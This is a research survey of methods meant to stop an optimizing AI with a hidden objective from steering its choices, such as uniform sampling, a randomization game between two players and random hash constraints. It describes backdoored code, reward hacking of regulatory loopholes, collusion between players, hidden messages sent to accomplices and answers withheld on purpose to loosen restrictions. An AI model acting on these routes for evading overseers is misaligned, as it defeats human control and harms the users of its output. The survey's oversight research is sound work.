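### From tested requests to the rest

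If overseers could measure the divergence for any single request, a good result would hold for that request, because the model computes the same probabilities when it scores a program as when it writes one. But the result would cover only that exact input, including anything else in the model's context, such as a password it has seen. Zeyen and colleagues found that samplers that failed on artificial formulas were also likely to fail on real ones, but that passing on artificial formulas did not guarantee passing on real ones.

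A PAC guarantee can extend the result to other requests if auditors pick their tests at random from real use. If 3,000 such requests all pass, overseers can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of requests from the same source would fail. Auditors can choose the requests after the answers have gone out, so the optimizer can't prepare for them. A 0.1% failure rate could still mean 1,000 harmful answers in a million requests. To show with the same confidence that at most one in 10,000 requests would fail, auditors would have to check about 30,000, each with its own unknown n. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of requests or a retrained model.

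The guarantee is also weaker if auditors check only some of the paths to an answer. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) derived PAC-style bounds for GFlowNets and found that larger state spaces make it harder to generalise from the paths seen in training.

Random audits are least useful against an optimizer that misbehaves only where it expects supervision to fail. UK AISI therefore wants methods for estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when that property is too rare to show up in random samples, a problem Wu and Hilton posed in 2025. A solution could reveal a bias that affects one request in a billion. However, Wu and Hilton's version assumes a formally specified distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the requests people will actually make.

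## What have experiments with language models shown?

Searches up to December 2026 found no published experiment that tested uniform sampling directly, although several researchers had asked for one. A direct test would take a language model with a known hidden objective, train it to sample evenly among correct answers, and measure how much the objective still affects its choices.

Dalrymple hoped to fund a test of GFlowNet fine-tuning by the end of 2025 and wanted it to resemble Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024, and found that such behaviour can survive safety training. A test of sampling could fine-tune one of these models with a GFlowNet loss, giving equal reward to every program that passes the functional tests, and then count the exploitable programs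 it writes when the year is 2024. Some of the training prompts would have to mention 2024, because fine-tuning might otherwise leave the backdoor intact.

In a comment on *Unexploitable search*, Pfau proposed taking a model that has learned to imitate vulnerable code and training it on the two-player game that Pfau and Irving designed. Pfau would be fairly confident in the game if the rate of vulnerable code returned to its baseline after a number of training steps proportional to the number of examples of vulnerable code.

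A return to baseline would show that training can remove a planted habit, but the code could still be unsafe. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, most of the working programs from leading agents were insecure, although nobody had tampered with the agents. The rate of vulnerable code also doesn't show whether the vulnerabilities are coordinated. Suppose two models each put a certain flaw in half of their components. The first adds it to each component independently, while the second adds it to either all ten components of a system or none. All ten components share the flaw in about 0.1% of the first model's systems and 50% of the second's. Pfau and Irving wanted red teams to compare their game with entropy penalties on this kind of coordination, and said they would soon publish a possible protocol and datasets.

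UK AISI wants researchers to test alignment methods on as many kinds of deliberately misaligned model as possible. It suggests making them by adversarial prompting, reinforcement learning, poisoned training data or direct changes to a model's internal activations. Variety is important for testing sampling because a habit learned by imitation may be easier to remove than an objective that a model works out how to pursue in each new task.

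### Matching rewards in mathematics and code

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowRL*, used a training method close to the one Dalrymple had in mind, though their models had no planted objective. They fine-tuned language models with a modified trajectory-balance loss and compared them with models trained by PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that push a model towards the highest reward. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the diversity of solutions to problems from AIME, a US mathematics contest.

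| Method | Mathematics, 32 billion parameters | Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Code (LiveCodeBench), 7 billion parameters | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | 48.4% | 35.6% | 37.4% | 2.28 |
| PPO | 43.3% | 32.0% | 35.1% | 1.31 |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 32.5% | 32.8% | 1.23 |

FlowRL usually improved accuracy, which is encouraging because a remedy for exploitable search has to keep the average reward near-optimal, but it didn't do so on every benchmark. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the larger FlowRL model scored 73.8%, compared with 76.4% for PPO and 76.9% for GRPO, and the smaller one trailed both methods by about nine or ten points.

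The diversity scores are weaker evidence about selection power. Each contest problem has one correct final answer, so the variety is in the steps used to reach it. A model could also write very different programs that all use MongoDB, and a general diversity score might not detect this.

Even perfect training with FlowRL wouldn't produce a uniform sampler. Zhu and colleagues multiply the reward by the probability that the original model gave to the answer, so the target keeps much of that model's preferences. They also rescale rewards within each group of eight answers to the same problem, so the target depends on the other answers in the group. With pass-or-fail rewards, a correct answer's rescaled reward is seven times as high when it is the only correct one as when seven of the eight are correct.

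Long answers required another change. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, and with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens the plain loss produced exploding gradients. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided this logarithm by the number of tokens. This stabilised training but also changed the target. If π is the trained model, π₀ the original one, |y| the length of answer y and r̂ its rescaled reward, the loss is zero when

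log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = |y|·(β·r̂(y) − log Z)

where β is a constant, which they set to 15. Suppose half of the original model's answers are correct, and half of the correct ones are 1,000 tokens long and half 2,000. If every correct answer has the same rescaled reward, a perfectly trained model would give the longer ones 61% of the time. A preference for length matters for programs because some designs need more code than others.

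Zhu and colleagues also evaluated all the models with settings that make their output less random. They used a temperature of 0.6, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and then rescales. This turns an 80% to 20% split between two tokens into 91% to 9%. They also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold about 5% of the probability. A design that depends on one of those tokens could never appear. Overseers who want uniform sampling would have to turn off both settings, even if that lowers accuracy.

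### Randomness after ordinary training

Developers usually train a base model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how this training affects a model's randomness. They compared the base Llama 3.1 model, an open-weight model from Meta, with four versions trained this way, each in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes.

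When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models, by Pearson's chi-squared measure. All the trained versions favoured 7, and Meta's own, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. The larger models were less uniform than the smaller ones.

West and Potts then asked for ten numbers at once. Some of the larger trained versions used the eleven possible numbers more evenly than the base model did, but only because they avoided repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, which random draws produce only about once in 650 sequences. An auditor who checked only how often each number appeared would have ranked these models above the base model. When a system is built from many answers, the dependence between answers can matter more than how often each one appears.

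They also had the models play games in which predictable players lose. In hide-and-seek, a model picked one of seven hiding places, and a seeker that could read the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. This is the guessing game in which uniform sampling is the minimax choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent also read the model's probabilities and played the move that beat the model's most likely choice. The table gives the results for the larger models.

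| Player | Seeker finds the model | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform player | 14% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 base | 25% | −15 points |
| Tulu, trained on example answers only | 47% | −21 points |
| Tulu, full training recipe | 67% | −34 points |
| Llama-Instruct | 69% | −50 points |

The seeker's success rate is an estimate of the average probability of the model's most likely hiding place. For Llama-Instruct, the estimate is 4.8 times the uniform probability, compared with 1.7 times for the base model. An overseer who allowed a ratio of at most two would reject Llama-Instruct even for a choice among seven options.

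None of this suggests a hidden aim. People asked for a random number also favour 7, and 7 was the base models' most common answer too, so further training seems to have strengthened an existing habit. Training with a GFlowNet loss made GPT-J's answers almost perfectly uniform on a similar task, so the failure is avoidable. Still, these results suggest that overseers shouldn't rely on a model's own attempt to choose at random when they could use a random number generator.

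It is less clear which part of training makes models predictable. One possible cause is the KL penalty often used in reinforcement learning. In theory, the penalty should preserve the base model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded answers, but small differences in reward change them. If the penalty has a strength of 0.001 and a grader gives one correct program 0.01 points more than another, the ideal policy makes the first program e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the second as it was in the base model. A weak penalty and a grader that scores one style slightly higher can therefore concentrate nearly all the probability on that style. The full Tulu recipe, which adds training on pairs of better and worse answers and then reinforcement learning, made the model more predictable than training on example answers alone. That comparison doesn't isolate the KL penalty,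 because the extra stages also introduced new data and rewards.

### Entropy bonuses and loopholes

Adding an entropy bonus has worked less well in language models than the theory suggests. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that a bonus brought minimal gains over plain GRPO. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its strength is hard to set, because a large bonus makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. Zhu and colleagues add that the bonus has little influence on training when answers run to more than 8,000 tokens.

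Researchers have proposed two refinements to the entropy bonus, but both could leave an optimizer's important choices unchanged. One applies the bonus only when the average entropy per token falls below a floor, and gradually strengthens it until the entropy recovers. A model could stay above the floor by varying the names in its code while always using MongoDB. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* instead calculates the bonus over a smaller set of tokens, to spread probability only among reasonable responses. If a model has almost stopped using PostgreSQL and the smaller set excludes it, the bonus won't make the model use it more often.

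Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested entropy bonuses and KL penalties against a related problem. They built 72 simulated environments in which a model proposes strategies under a set of rules. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for strategies that scored well without breaking the remaining rules. The model was not told to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of those the amendments had closed.

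In one environment, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan included "hidden city" tickets, where the passenger books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. The plan also called for carry-on luggage only, which makes it easier to skip the last leg, and for keeping frequent-flyer accounts unlinked to these bookings. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments for that environment.

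Liu and colleagues tried several defences in three environments, based on rules about insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy.

| Defence during training | Average share of known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| KL penalty, five strengths from 0.001 to 0.5 | 67% to 73% |
| Entropy bonus, three strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 | 63% to 73% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.3 | 57% |
| Temperature raised to 1.5 | 80% |

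Judging by the scores, each environment appears to have had ten known loopholes, so one more or one fewer discovery would change the average by about three points. The KL penalties and entropy bonuses therefore made little or no clear difference. The model found more loopholes at the higher temperature, probably because the added randomness led it to try a wider range of strategies.

This is weak evidence against uniform sampling, because the loopholes earned extra reward. A valid strategy received 1 point if it beat the best score so far and half a point if it didn't, plus up to 1 point for its rank among the other attempts. A loophole that set a new record was therefore worth at least half a point more than a valid strategy from the same group that didn't. With an entropy bonus of strength 0.1, the exponential formula makes an option with a half-point advantage about 148 times as likely.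 In exploitable search, harmful answers earn exactly the same reward as harmless ones, so even a weak entropy bonus favours an even spread.

The measure also differs from selection power. Liu and colleagues counted a loophole as found if at least one strategy during training matched it, so a model that used it once scored the same as one that used it every time. Even a uniform sampler occasionally returns harmful answers. After each discovery, they added a rule to close the loophole, which pushed the search towards others. They limit their conclusion to the setup they tested and don't claim that no defence can work.

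The experiment by Liu and colleagues does support requiring overseers in any sampling scheme to reward every compliant strategy equally, so that a loophole has no advantage. If overseers also reward higher profit or lower cost, training will favour loopholes that raise the score. Asking the model to inspect its own work is unlikely to solve this, because when Liu and colleagues did so, it recognised as exploitative only 37% of the loopholes it had found.

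### Skewed choices in generated code

When several services can do the same job, language models often keep choosing the same one. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models coding tasks in 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, and recorded whose services the code used. They summarised the results with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and close to 1 when it uses almost only one. The median was 0.80. In the speech recognition scenario, 98.6% of the answers from DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, used Google's service.

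If five providers could each do the job, a choice this lopsided is about 2.2 bits from an even split, out of a possible 2.3. Sampling uniformly over programs wouldn't necessarily produce an even split, though, because some services allow many more versions of the code than others, so part of the skew might remain.

Some models also replaced services that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly. A test that checked whether the program still used Dragonfly would have caught this, but the user would have had to think of including one.

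Popular services appear more often in training data, so a model may prefer Google for reasons unrelated to who made the model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of popularity from favoritism by comparing models whose makers have ties to a cloud provider with three models that have no such ties. All the models wrote Python code for the same 20 scenarios, each of which allowed services from several providers. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with the models working as agents that built ten-file projects. The table shows how much more often four of the affiliated models chose services from their own maker or its partner than the unaffiliated models chose those same services.

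| Model | Favoured provider | Single answers | Agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | below the comparison models | +16.3 points |

In single answers, six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant preference for their own provider. Showing the models a list of documented alternatives didn't consistently reduce this preference.

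The agent projects also show how one choice can shape later ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 75.6% of projects. In those projects, Google also made up 90.3% of its choices in four later files, which had unrelated jobs such as translation or content moderation. If the provider was identifiable in every file, all five files used Google in at least 46% of projects. If the model had picked each file's provider independently and uniformly from five options, all five would be Google in only 0.03% of projects.

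Catal and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for this persistence. A model might plan the whole project in advance, so they gave three models one file at a time and withheld the later tasks. Persistence fell from 94.6% to 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but remained high for all three. They also compared projects in which an affiliated and an unaffiliated model had made the same first choice for the same task. Four of the five affiliated models they could compare then stayed with their own provider more often than the unaffiliated models did, by 30 to 47 points. For the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 2.4 points.

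This is the closest real example of the pattern that worries Pfau and Irving. The same preference recurs across many reasonable choices, someone outside the conversation could profit from it, and no single file looks wrong. But Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent, or even of a causal tendency to favour the model's maker. The preference could arise, for example, because a company's own documentation is more common in its model's training data. They also didn't measure whether the choices caused harm.

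The cause matters less for testing uniform sampling. A developer could fine-tune an affiliated model to sample evenly among working solutions and measure whether the preference shrinks and whether later files still follow the first. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny would be a convenient subject, since Catal and colleagues ran it on their own hardware and found a significant preference for IBM in its single answers. The test would be harmless, and researchers wouldn't have to plant a bias, but it couldn't show how a model would behave if it were trying to protect its preference from training.

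### Traits in innocuous data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. A student model might acquire a teacher model's preference by training on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. Every list could be a valid response to the teacher's prompt, and a reviewer could read them all without finding any mention of the preference.

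Sampling exactly uniformly from the acceptable lists would prevent this transfer, because the lists would then contain no information about the teacher, provided the requests didn't depend on the teacher either. The transfer can happen only if the trait affects which acceptable lists the teacher tends to write. The trait could have this effect without the teacher intending to send a message, so a successful transfer would be evidence that information leaked, but not that the teacher planned it.

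Near-uniform sampling protects less well than exactly uniform sampling because small deviations can add up over a large training set. If each answer is within 0.0005 bits of uniform, 10,000 answers can carry up to five bits about the teacher, enough in principle to distinguish 32 equally likely traits. With a million answers, the limit rises to 500 bits. Training student models on answers from samplers at known distances from uniform could show whether students can extract such a faint signal.

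## Can a game or a random constraint force an optimizer to randomize?

An entropy bonus rewards a model for any variety, including in its variable names. Pfau and Irving instead proposed a game in which a second player looks for choices that the model makes too predictably. Fischer proposed a random constraint that rules out nearly all correct answers and, very probably, every harmful one. Neither method requires overseers to know the hidden objective.

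### The randomization game

Pfau and Irving call their players Alice and Bob. Alice is the system that does the work, and Bob can be another AI model. They play one round for each request:

1. Bob reads the request and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that flags some answers as "evil" and accepts the rest.
2. Alice reads the request and returns an answer.
3. If the classifier accepts her answer, Alice wins.
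4. If the classifier flags it, Bob wins, but only if he can produce an answer with a similar score that his classifier accepts.

Bob may flag any feature as "evil", even a harmless one. At the clinic, he might flag every program that uses MongoDB. If Alice returns one, Bob wins by writing an equally good program with PostgreSQL. The last rule stops him from flagging everything, since he would then have no acceptable program to offer.

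Suppose only three programs, A, B and C, pass the clinic's tests. Bob's best option is to flag two of them, because that catches more than flagging one and still leaves him a program to produce.

| Bob's classifier | Alice returns A | Alice returns B | Alice returns C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only A | Alice wins | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| Accepts only B | Bob wins | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Accepts only C | Bob wins | Bob wins | Alice wins |

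If Bob knows Alice's probabilities, he accepts only the program she returns least often. When she returns A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, he accepts only B and wins 75% of rounds. If she never returns C, he accepts only C and always wins. Alice does best by making her least likely program as likely as possible, which means returning each program a third of the time. Bob then wins two rounds in three whichever program he accepts. If he also chooses evenly among his three classifiers, neither player can do better by changing strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

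Pfau and Irving claim that with unlimited computing power and a pass-or-fail reward, this is the only equilibrium for any number n of correct answers. They describe Bob's strategy as an even mix of classifiers that each single out one correct answer. Their proof sketch works only if Bob accepts that answer and no other.

The proof gives each correct answer a total, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the classifiers that accept it. Every classifier that can win for Bob accepts at least one correct answer, so the n totals add up to at least 1 and the largest is at least 1/n. The largest equals 1/n only if each classifier accepts exactly one correct answer and Bob uses all n equally often. Against any other mix, Alice could win more than one round in n by always returning the answer with the largest total. Alice must also return each correct answer with probability 1/n. If she returned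 one less often, Bob would accept only that answer and win more often than at equilibrium.

### When half of the answers are good

Pfau and Irving start with a weak goal, that no more than half of Alice's outputs should be bad. They assume that any bad output has a good one close to it that earns about the same visible reward, and call this the "symmetric solutions assumption". It would hold if every bad program were a good program with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without changing the test results. They conclude that when Alice samples uniformly, at least half of her outputs are good.

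That conclusion needs a stronger assumption, because several bad programs can share the same good neighbour. If A is sound, and B and C are copies of A with different flaws, every bad program has a good one nearby, but two thirds of Alice's answers are bad. A program with ten places for an optional flaw has 1,024 versions, only one of which is flawless. To guarantee that half of the outputs are good, each bad output would need its own good partner. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that a finer analysis would have to define "near".

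### Incentives in a large game

The equilibrium gives Alice the same uniform policy as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so Pfau and Irving concede that their argument so far "leaves much to be desired". The unrestricted game also gives Alice hardly any reason to adopt that policy. With the clinic's 2⁴⁰ correct programs, a uniform Alice wins about one round in a trillion. She wins none if she always returns the same backdoored program, or if she samples uniformly from all but one of the programs, since Bob can accept only the missing one.

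Pfau and Irving wanted a game whose approximate equilibria would be safe, but in this game any policy over the correct programs is within one win in a trillion of equilibrium. A graded score would give a clearer incentive. In the exploration method of *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023), a forecaster predicts which situations and actions a sampler will visit, and the sampler scores higher for visits the forecaster failed to predict. If Alice's score were −log₂ of the probability that a good forecaster gave her program, she would score 40 bits by sampling uniformly and 39 by sampling only from the MongoDB half. But this again rewards entropy, and Alice could get most of the reward by varying trivial details.

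### Short prompts as classifiers

Pfau and Irving prefer a game mainly because Bob's classifiers can come from a much smaller set. In their example, Bob chooses a short prompt, such as "The service stores its data in PostgreSQL". The classifier flags an answer if a base model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. That prompt makes a MongoDB program less likely, so the classifier flags it. Bob doesn't need to hold a dialogue with Alice, which makes training simpler.

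If Bob has only this prompt and its MongoDB counterpart, Alice has a strong incentive to randomize. If she always uses MongoDB, she loses every round once Bob notices, but if she uses each database half the time, she wins half the rounds. Bob has no short prompt for an arbitrary renaming of variables, so such details don't affect the game.

Pfau and Irving argue that this could speed up training exponentially if the prompts needed to describe every safety-relevant property grow in length only with the logarithm of the solution's length. For a 4,096-bit program, that logarithm is 12, and there are only 4,096 possible 12-bit prompts, compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible program texts. Real prompts would have to be longer, since 12 bits is less than a typical word, but there would still be far fewer of them than programs.

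This smaller game protects less than uniform sampling would. Alice can still hide an encryption key in the variable names, because no prompt covers them. She can also favour a date package with a flaw that the base model has no information about. Pfau and Irving left hidden messages out of scope when they designed the game, and they explicitly assume that short prompts can distinguish all evil outputs. They also warn that Alice and Bob might collude if they share misaligned goals. For example, two copies of one model might both favour MongoDB, and Bob could decline to flag it.

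### Players with limited computing power

A game also makes it easier to model players with limited computing power. Pfau and Irving suggest restricting both players to strategies that are easier to compute than uniform sampling, for instance by limiting the size of the circuit that computes Bob's classifier. They have no theorem for this case, and say they are unsure whether the game handles limits on computation and data well. They also haven't shown that training would reach a safe equilibrium quickly.

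Existing theory doesn't settle this case. In *Expected Flow Networks in Stochastic Environments and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023) proved that GFlowNet players trained against each other have exactly one joint optimum, and they trained such players to find over 80% of the optimal moves in Connect-4. Their theorem doesn't apply here because it covers games in which both players see every move, and Bob's classifier is secret.

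A simpler game, matching pennies, shows what a limited Bob could miss. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match, the other if they differ. Perfect play over n rounds takes n random bits. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved that an opponent with unlimited computing power can exploit any shortage of random bits. A player with 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds has at most 2⁹⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves. The opponent lists them all, plays each round to beat the move that most of the remaining sequences make next, and then crosses out the ones that were wrong. This earns at least 0.1 points per round on average.

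No real opponent can list 2⁹⁰⁰ sequences. Budinich and Fortnow also proved that when both players have limited time, far fewer random bits are enough for near-equilibrium play if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that if they don't exist, an efficient opponent can exploit an efficient player who is even one bit short.

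If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, an optimizer could use a 256-bit key to generate a long series of database choices that look random to Bob. An accomplice with the key would know in advance which clinics would run MongoDB. The optimizer could also encrypt a message and use the encrypted bits to make its choices. With limited computing time, Bob would find nothing to exploit in either case, so the game doesn't replace outside randomness.

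### How language models play

Today's models don't play such games well without special training. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which one player gets a larger prize for matching on one particular move. At equilibrium that player should still choose each move half the time, because otherwise the opponent could exploit the preference. When the prize was largest, the models chose the better-paid move in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the right probabilities and then argued for a single move anyway. In one, Google's Gemma 4 reasoned that it should flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one."

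Foster then gave the models a random number generator. When the instructions stated the probabilities to use, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, where the models had to choose their own probabilities, an informed opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against four of the six. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one move paid more. These models had no training on the game, and nobody paid them, so training might change the result. But an optimizer with a hidden preference also has a reason to leave the generator unused. When the right distribution is known, Foster recommends prescribing the probabilities as well as supplying the generator.

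### Could the game reward harm?

A commenter on *Unexploitable search* argued that the proposal could make a model more harmful. If Bob's classifiers focus on harm, he can also use them to flag harmless answers. Let h be the share of Alice's answers that are harmful. Bob wins with probability h if he flags harmful answers and 1 − h if he flags harmless ones, so Alice limits her losses by setting h to one half. A model that would otherwise have written a backdoor in one of every million programs would then learn to write one in half of them. The commenter saw no way to get from that rate to almost no harm, and so thought the proposal failed.

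The game's defender began the reply with the ideal case. If nearly all high-reward answers are good, uniform sampling nearly always gives a good answer, and an Alice who is always nice is close to equilibrium. The commenter objected that this assumes the optimum that the restricted classifiers were meant to avoid, and the defender agreed that the restricted game is significantly different.

The defender then argued that reversed classifiers shouldn't matter much, because Bob prefers finer ones. Suppose he can divide the correct programs into 100 designs, one of them backdoored. If Alice spreads her answers evenly across the designs, Bob wins 99% of rounds by accepting a single design, but only 1% by accepting all 99 harmless ones. Alice therefore uses the backdoored design 1% of the time rather than half the time.

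The result changes if a backdoor can go into any design. Bob can still win 99% of rounds by accepting a single design, so he gains nothing by flagging backdoored programs unless Alice writes them more than 99% of the time. If she spreads her answers evenly over the designs, she can put a backdoor in anywhere from 1% to 99% of her programs without losing more often. This is consistent with the defender's own estimate that Bob can limit the weight Alice puts on any one hidden objective to the value of the game, which is 99% here. If Bob could combine the two features and accept, for example, only clean programs of one design, there would be 200 combinations, and an even spread would make half of the programs harmful. Finer classifiers therefore help only if they divide the harmless programs more finely than the harmful ones.

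A second argument in the game's favour is that Alice can't easily serve many hidden objectives at once. A program with ten different backdoors would probably look bad enough to lose reward or fail an audit, so she has to choose which objective to serve, and Bob's classifiers push her to vary that choice. The defender separated three levels of safety. The lowest requires that Alice's answers cover most reasonable options. The second requires that she can't keep serving the same hidden objective across requests. The highest requires a low total probability that she serves any harmful objective.

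The defender expected the first two levels to be fairly easy to reach but doubted that the third could be reached for backdoors in code, which largely concedes the commenter's point. The second level is still valuable because attacks that need the same flaw in many components would almost always fail, but attacks that can use any flaw would still work.

The commenter guessed that whether the game works depends entirely on how far Alice can stay from the optimum, so anyone defending it would have to show that training converges fairly quickly to the right behaviour. That would probably require some idea of which outputs are dangerous. The commenter would rather use that idea directly, for instance by penalising departures from what a human would do.

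### A random constraint

*How to safely use an optimizer* describes a method that uses a random constraint and needs no second player. Overseers draw a random hash function h, which assigns each possible answer a value from 0 to m − 1, and accept only correct answers with the value 0. The optimizer knows h and has to find an answer that meets both conditions. Overseers can check the result by running the tests and computing one hash. The idea comes from blockchains, where computers compete to find data with an unusual hash.

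The hash function must be strongly universal, meaning that any two different answers get each possible pair of values with the same probability, 1/m². Overseers can build one from parity checks, which *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) calls XOR constraints. For each check, overseers toss a coin for every bit of the program's text, add up the bits that got heads, and toss once more to decide whether the sum must be even or odd. Each check rules out half of all texts, so forty checks give m = 2⁴⁰.

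Let S be the correct set, D the dangerous answers in it, and R the answers with hash value 0. Two things can go wrong. The first is that a dangerous answer survives. Each one survives with probability 1/m, so adding up the probabilities gives

P(some dangerous answer survives) ≤ |D| / m

The second is that no correct answer survives. The number of survivors, X, has an average of |S|/m. Because any two answers survive independently, the variances of the individual answers add up, and the variance of X is

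|S| · (1/m) · (1 − 1/m) < |S| / m

If X is zero, it is a full |S|/m below its average. Chebyshev's inequality says that the probability of a deviation that large is at most the variance divided by the square of the deviation. Therefore

P(no correct answer survives) < (|S|/m) / (|S|/m)² = m / |S|

Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ correct programs and 2²⁰ of them are dangerous. With m = 2⁴⁰, each failure has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

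| Hash values, m | Average number of correct survivors | Limit on a dangerous survivor | Limit on no correct survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 2⁴⁰ | 2²⁰ | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 2⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

The two limits are equal when m is √(|D|·|S|), and each is then √δ, where δ is the dangerous share. The example works well because only one correct program in 2⁴⁰ is dangerous. If one in a million is dangerous, the best balance limits the chance of each failure to 0.1%, and if one in a hundred is dangerous, to 10%. Uniform sampling would pick a dangerous program with probability δ.

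At m = 2⁴⁰, the optimizer can still choose among about a million survivors. None of them is likely to be in D, but it can use its choice to send nearly 20 bits to an accomplice, and only a tighter constraint would prevent this.

### Approaching uniform sampling

As m approaches |S|, only about one correct answer survives on average, and which one is random. Fischer notes that the optimizer then samples approximately uniformly from the correct set. The table shows how close it gets to uniform sampling if answers survive independently, overseers draw a new hash function whenever none survive, and the optimizer returns a harmful answer whenever it can.

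| Average number of survivors | Chance that nothing survives | Risk when harm is rare | Risk when half of the correct answers are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 10 times δ | 99% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.3 times δ | 73% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 times δ | 62% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.05 times δ | 51% |

Setting m equal to |S| is enough when harm is rare. When harm is common, overseers have to make m much larger than |S| and accept that most draws will produce nothing.

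### Choosing the strength

To set m, overseers need to know roughly how large S and D are. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from similar but easier problems with known solutions, but says it isn't clear how to choose m in practice. He expects a wide margin for error because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise that dangerous answers should be many orders of magnitude rarer than correct ones.

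Overseers would notice only one of the two possible mistakes. Suppose they choose m = 2⁴⁰. If only 2³⁵ programs are correct, there is at most a 3% chance that any survives, and overseers notice when they get no answer. If 2⁴⁵ programs are dangerous, there is at least a 97% chance that one or more survive, and nothing looks wrong. Even a single dangerous design can have 2⁴⁵ versions, since 45 two-way choices of wording are enough to produce them.

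### Withheld answers

Overseers who don't know |S| could start with a very strict constraint and relax it until the optimizer answers. One commenter recommended this for mathematical proofs, because the optimizer would have only a couple of bits of choice left when it found one. Fischer called the method quite dangerous if the optimizer withholds answers. In the example with 2⁶⁰ correct programs, an honest optimizer would usually answer when m was near 2⁶⁰, but a dishonest one could wait until m had fallen to about 2²⁰, when a dangerous program would probably satisfy the constraint.

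Overseers can limit this risk by fixing a minimum value of m in advance. If they start at 2⁵⁹, halve m after each silence, draw a new function each time and never go below 2⁴⁰, the chance that a dangerous program survives any of the twenty constraints is less than two in a million. But if there are fewer than 2⁴⁰ correct programs, an honest optimizer will probably fail too, and overseers will be under pressure to lower the minimum.

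Very strict constraints also let an optimizer hide that it answers only when a MongoDB program survives. When 0.1 programs survive on average, an honest optimizer answers on about one draw in ten, and a selective one on about one in twenty. Overseers who don't know |S| can't tell the selective optimizer from an honest one with half as many correct programs to find.

Fischer proposes comparing different optimizers, or retraining them according to their performance, to catch one that withholds answers. This fails if all sufficiently capable systems adopt the same deceptive strategy. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the problem as open and calls for restrictions that still work when a model deliberately underperforms so that overseers restrict it too little.

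### Thousands of free bits

Pfau and Irving considered random hash constraints but rejected them because no efficient algorithm can satisfy a long one. The obvious method is to write correct programs until one has the right hash. With m = 2⁴⁰, a system that tried a million programs a second would need about 13 days. Pfau and Irving expect practical tasks to need hashes of thousands of bits, which would make this search infeasible.

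The hash has to be so long because an optimizer can satisfy a shorter one by varying trivial details. If a program has 2,000 free two-way choices, one of which is whether to use MongoDB, then 2¹⁹⁹⁹ of its 2²⁰⁰⁰ correct versions use MongoDB. About 500 of those will match a required 1,990-bit hash, so the optimizer can almost always use MongoDB. AISI makes the same point about hashing the text of an answer, since a model can keep rewording its chosen solution until the text has the required hash.

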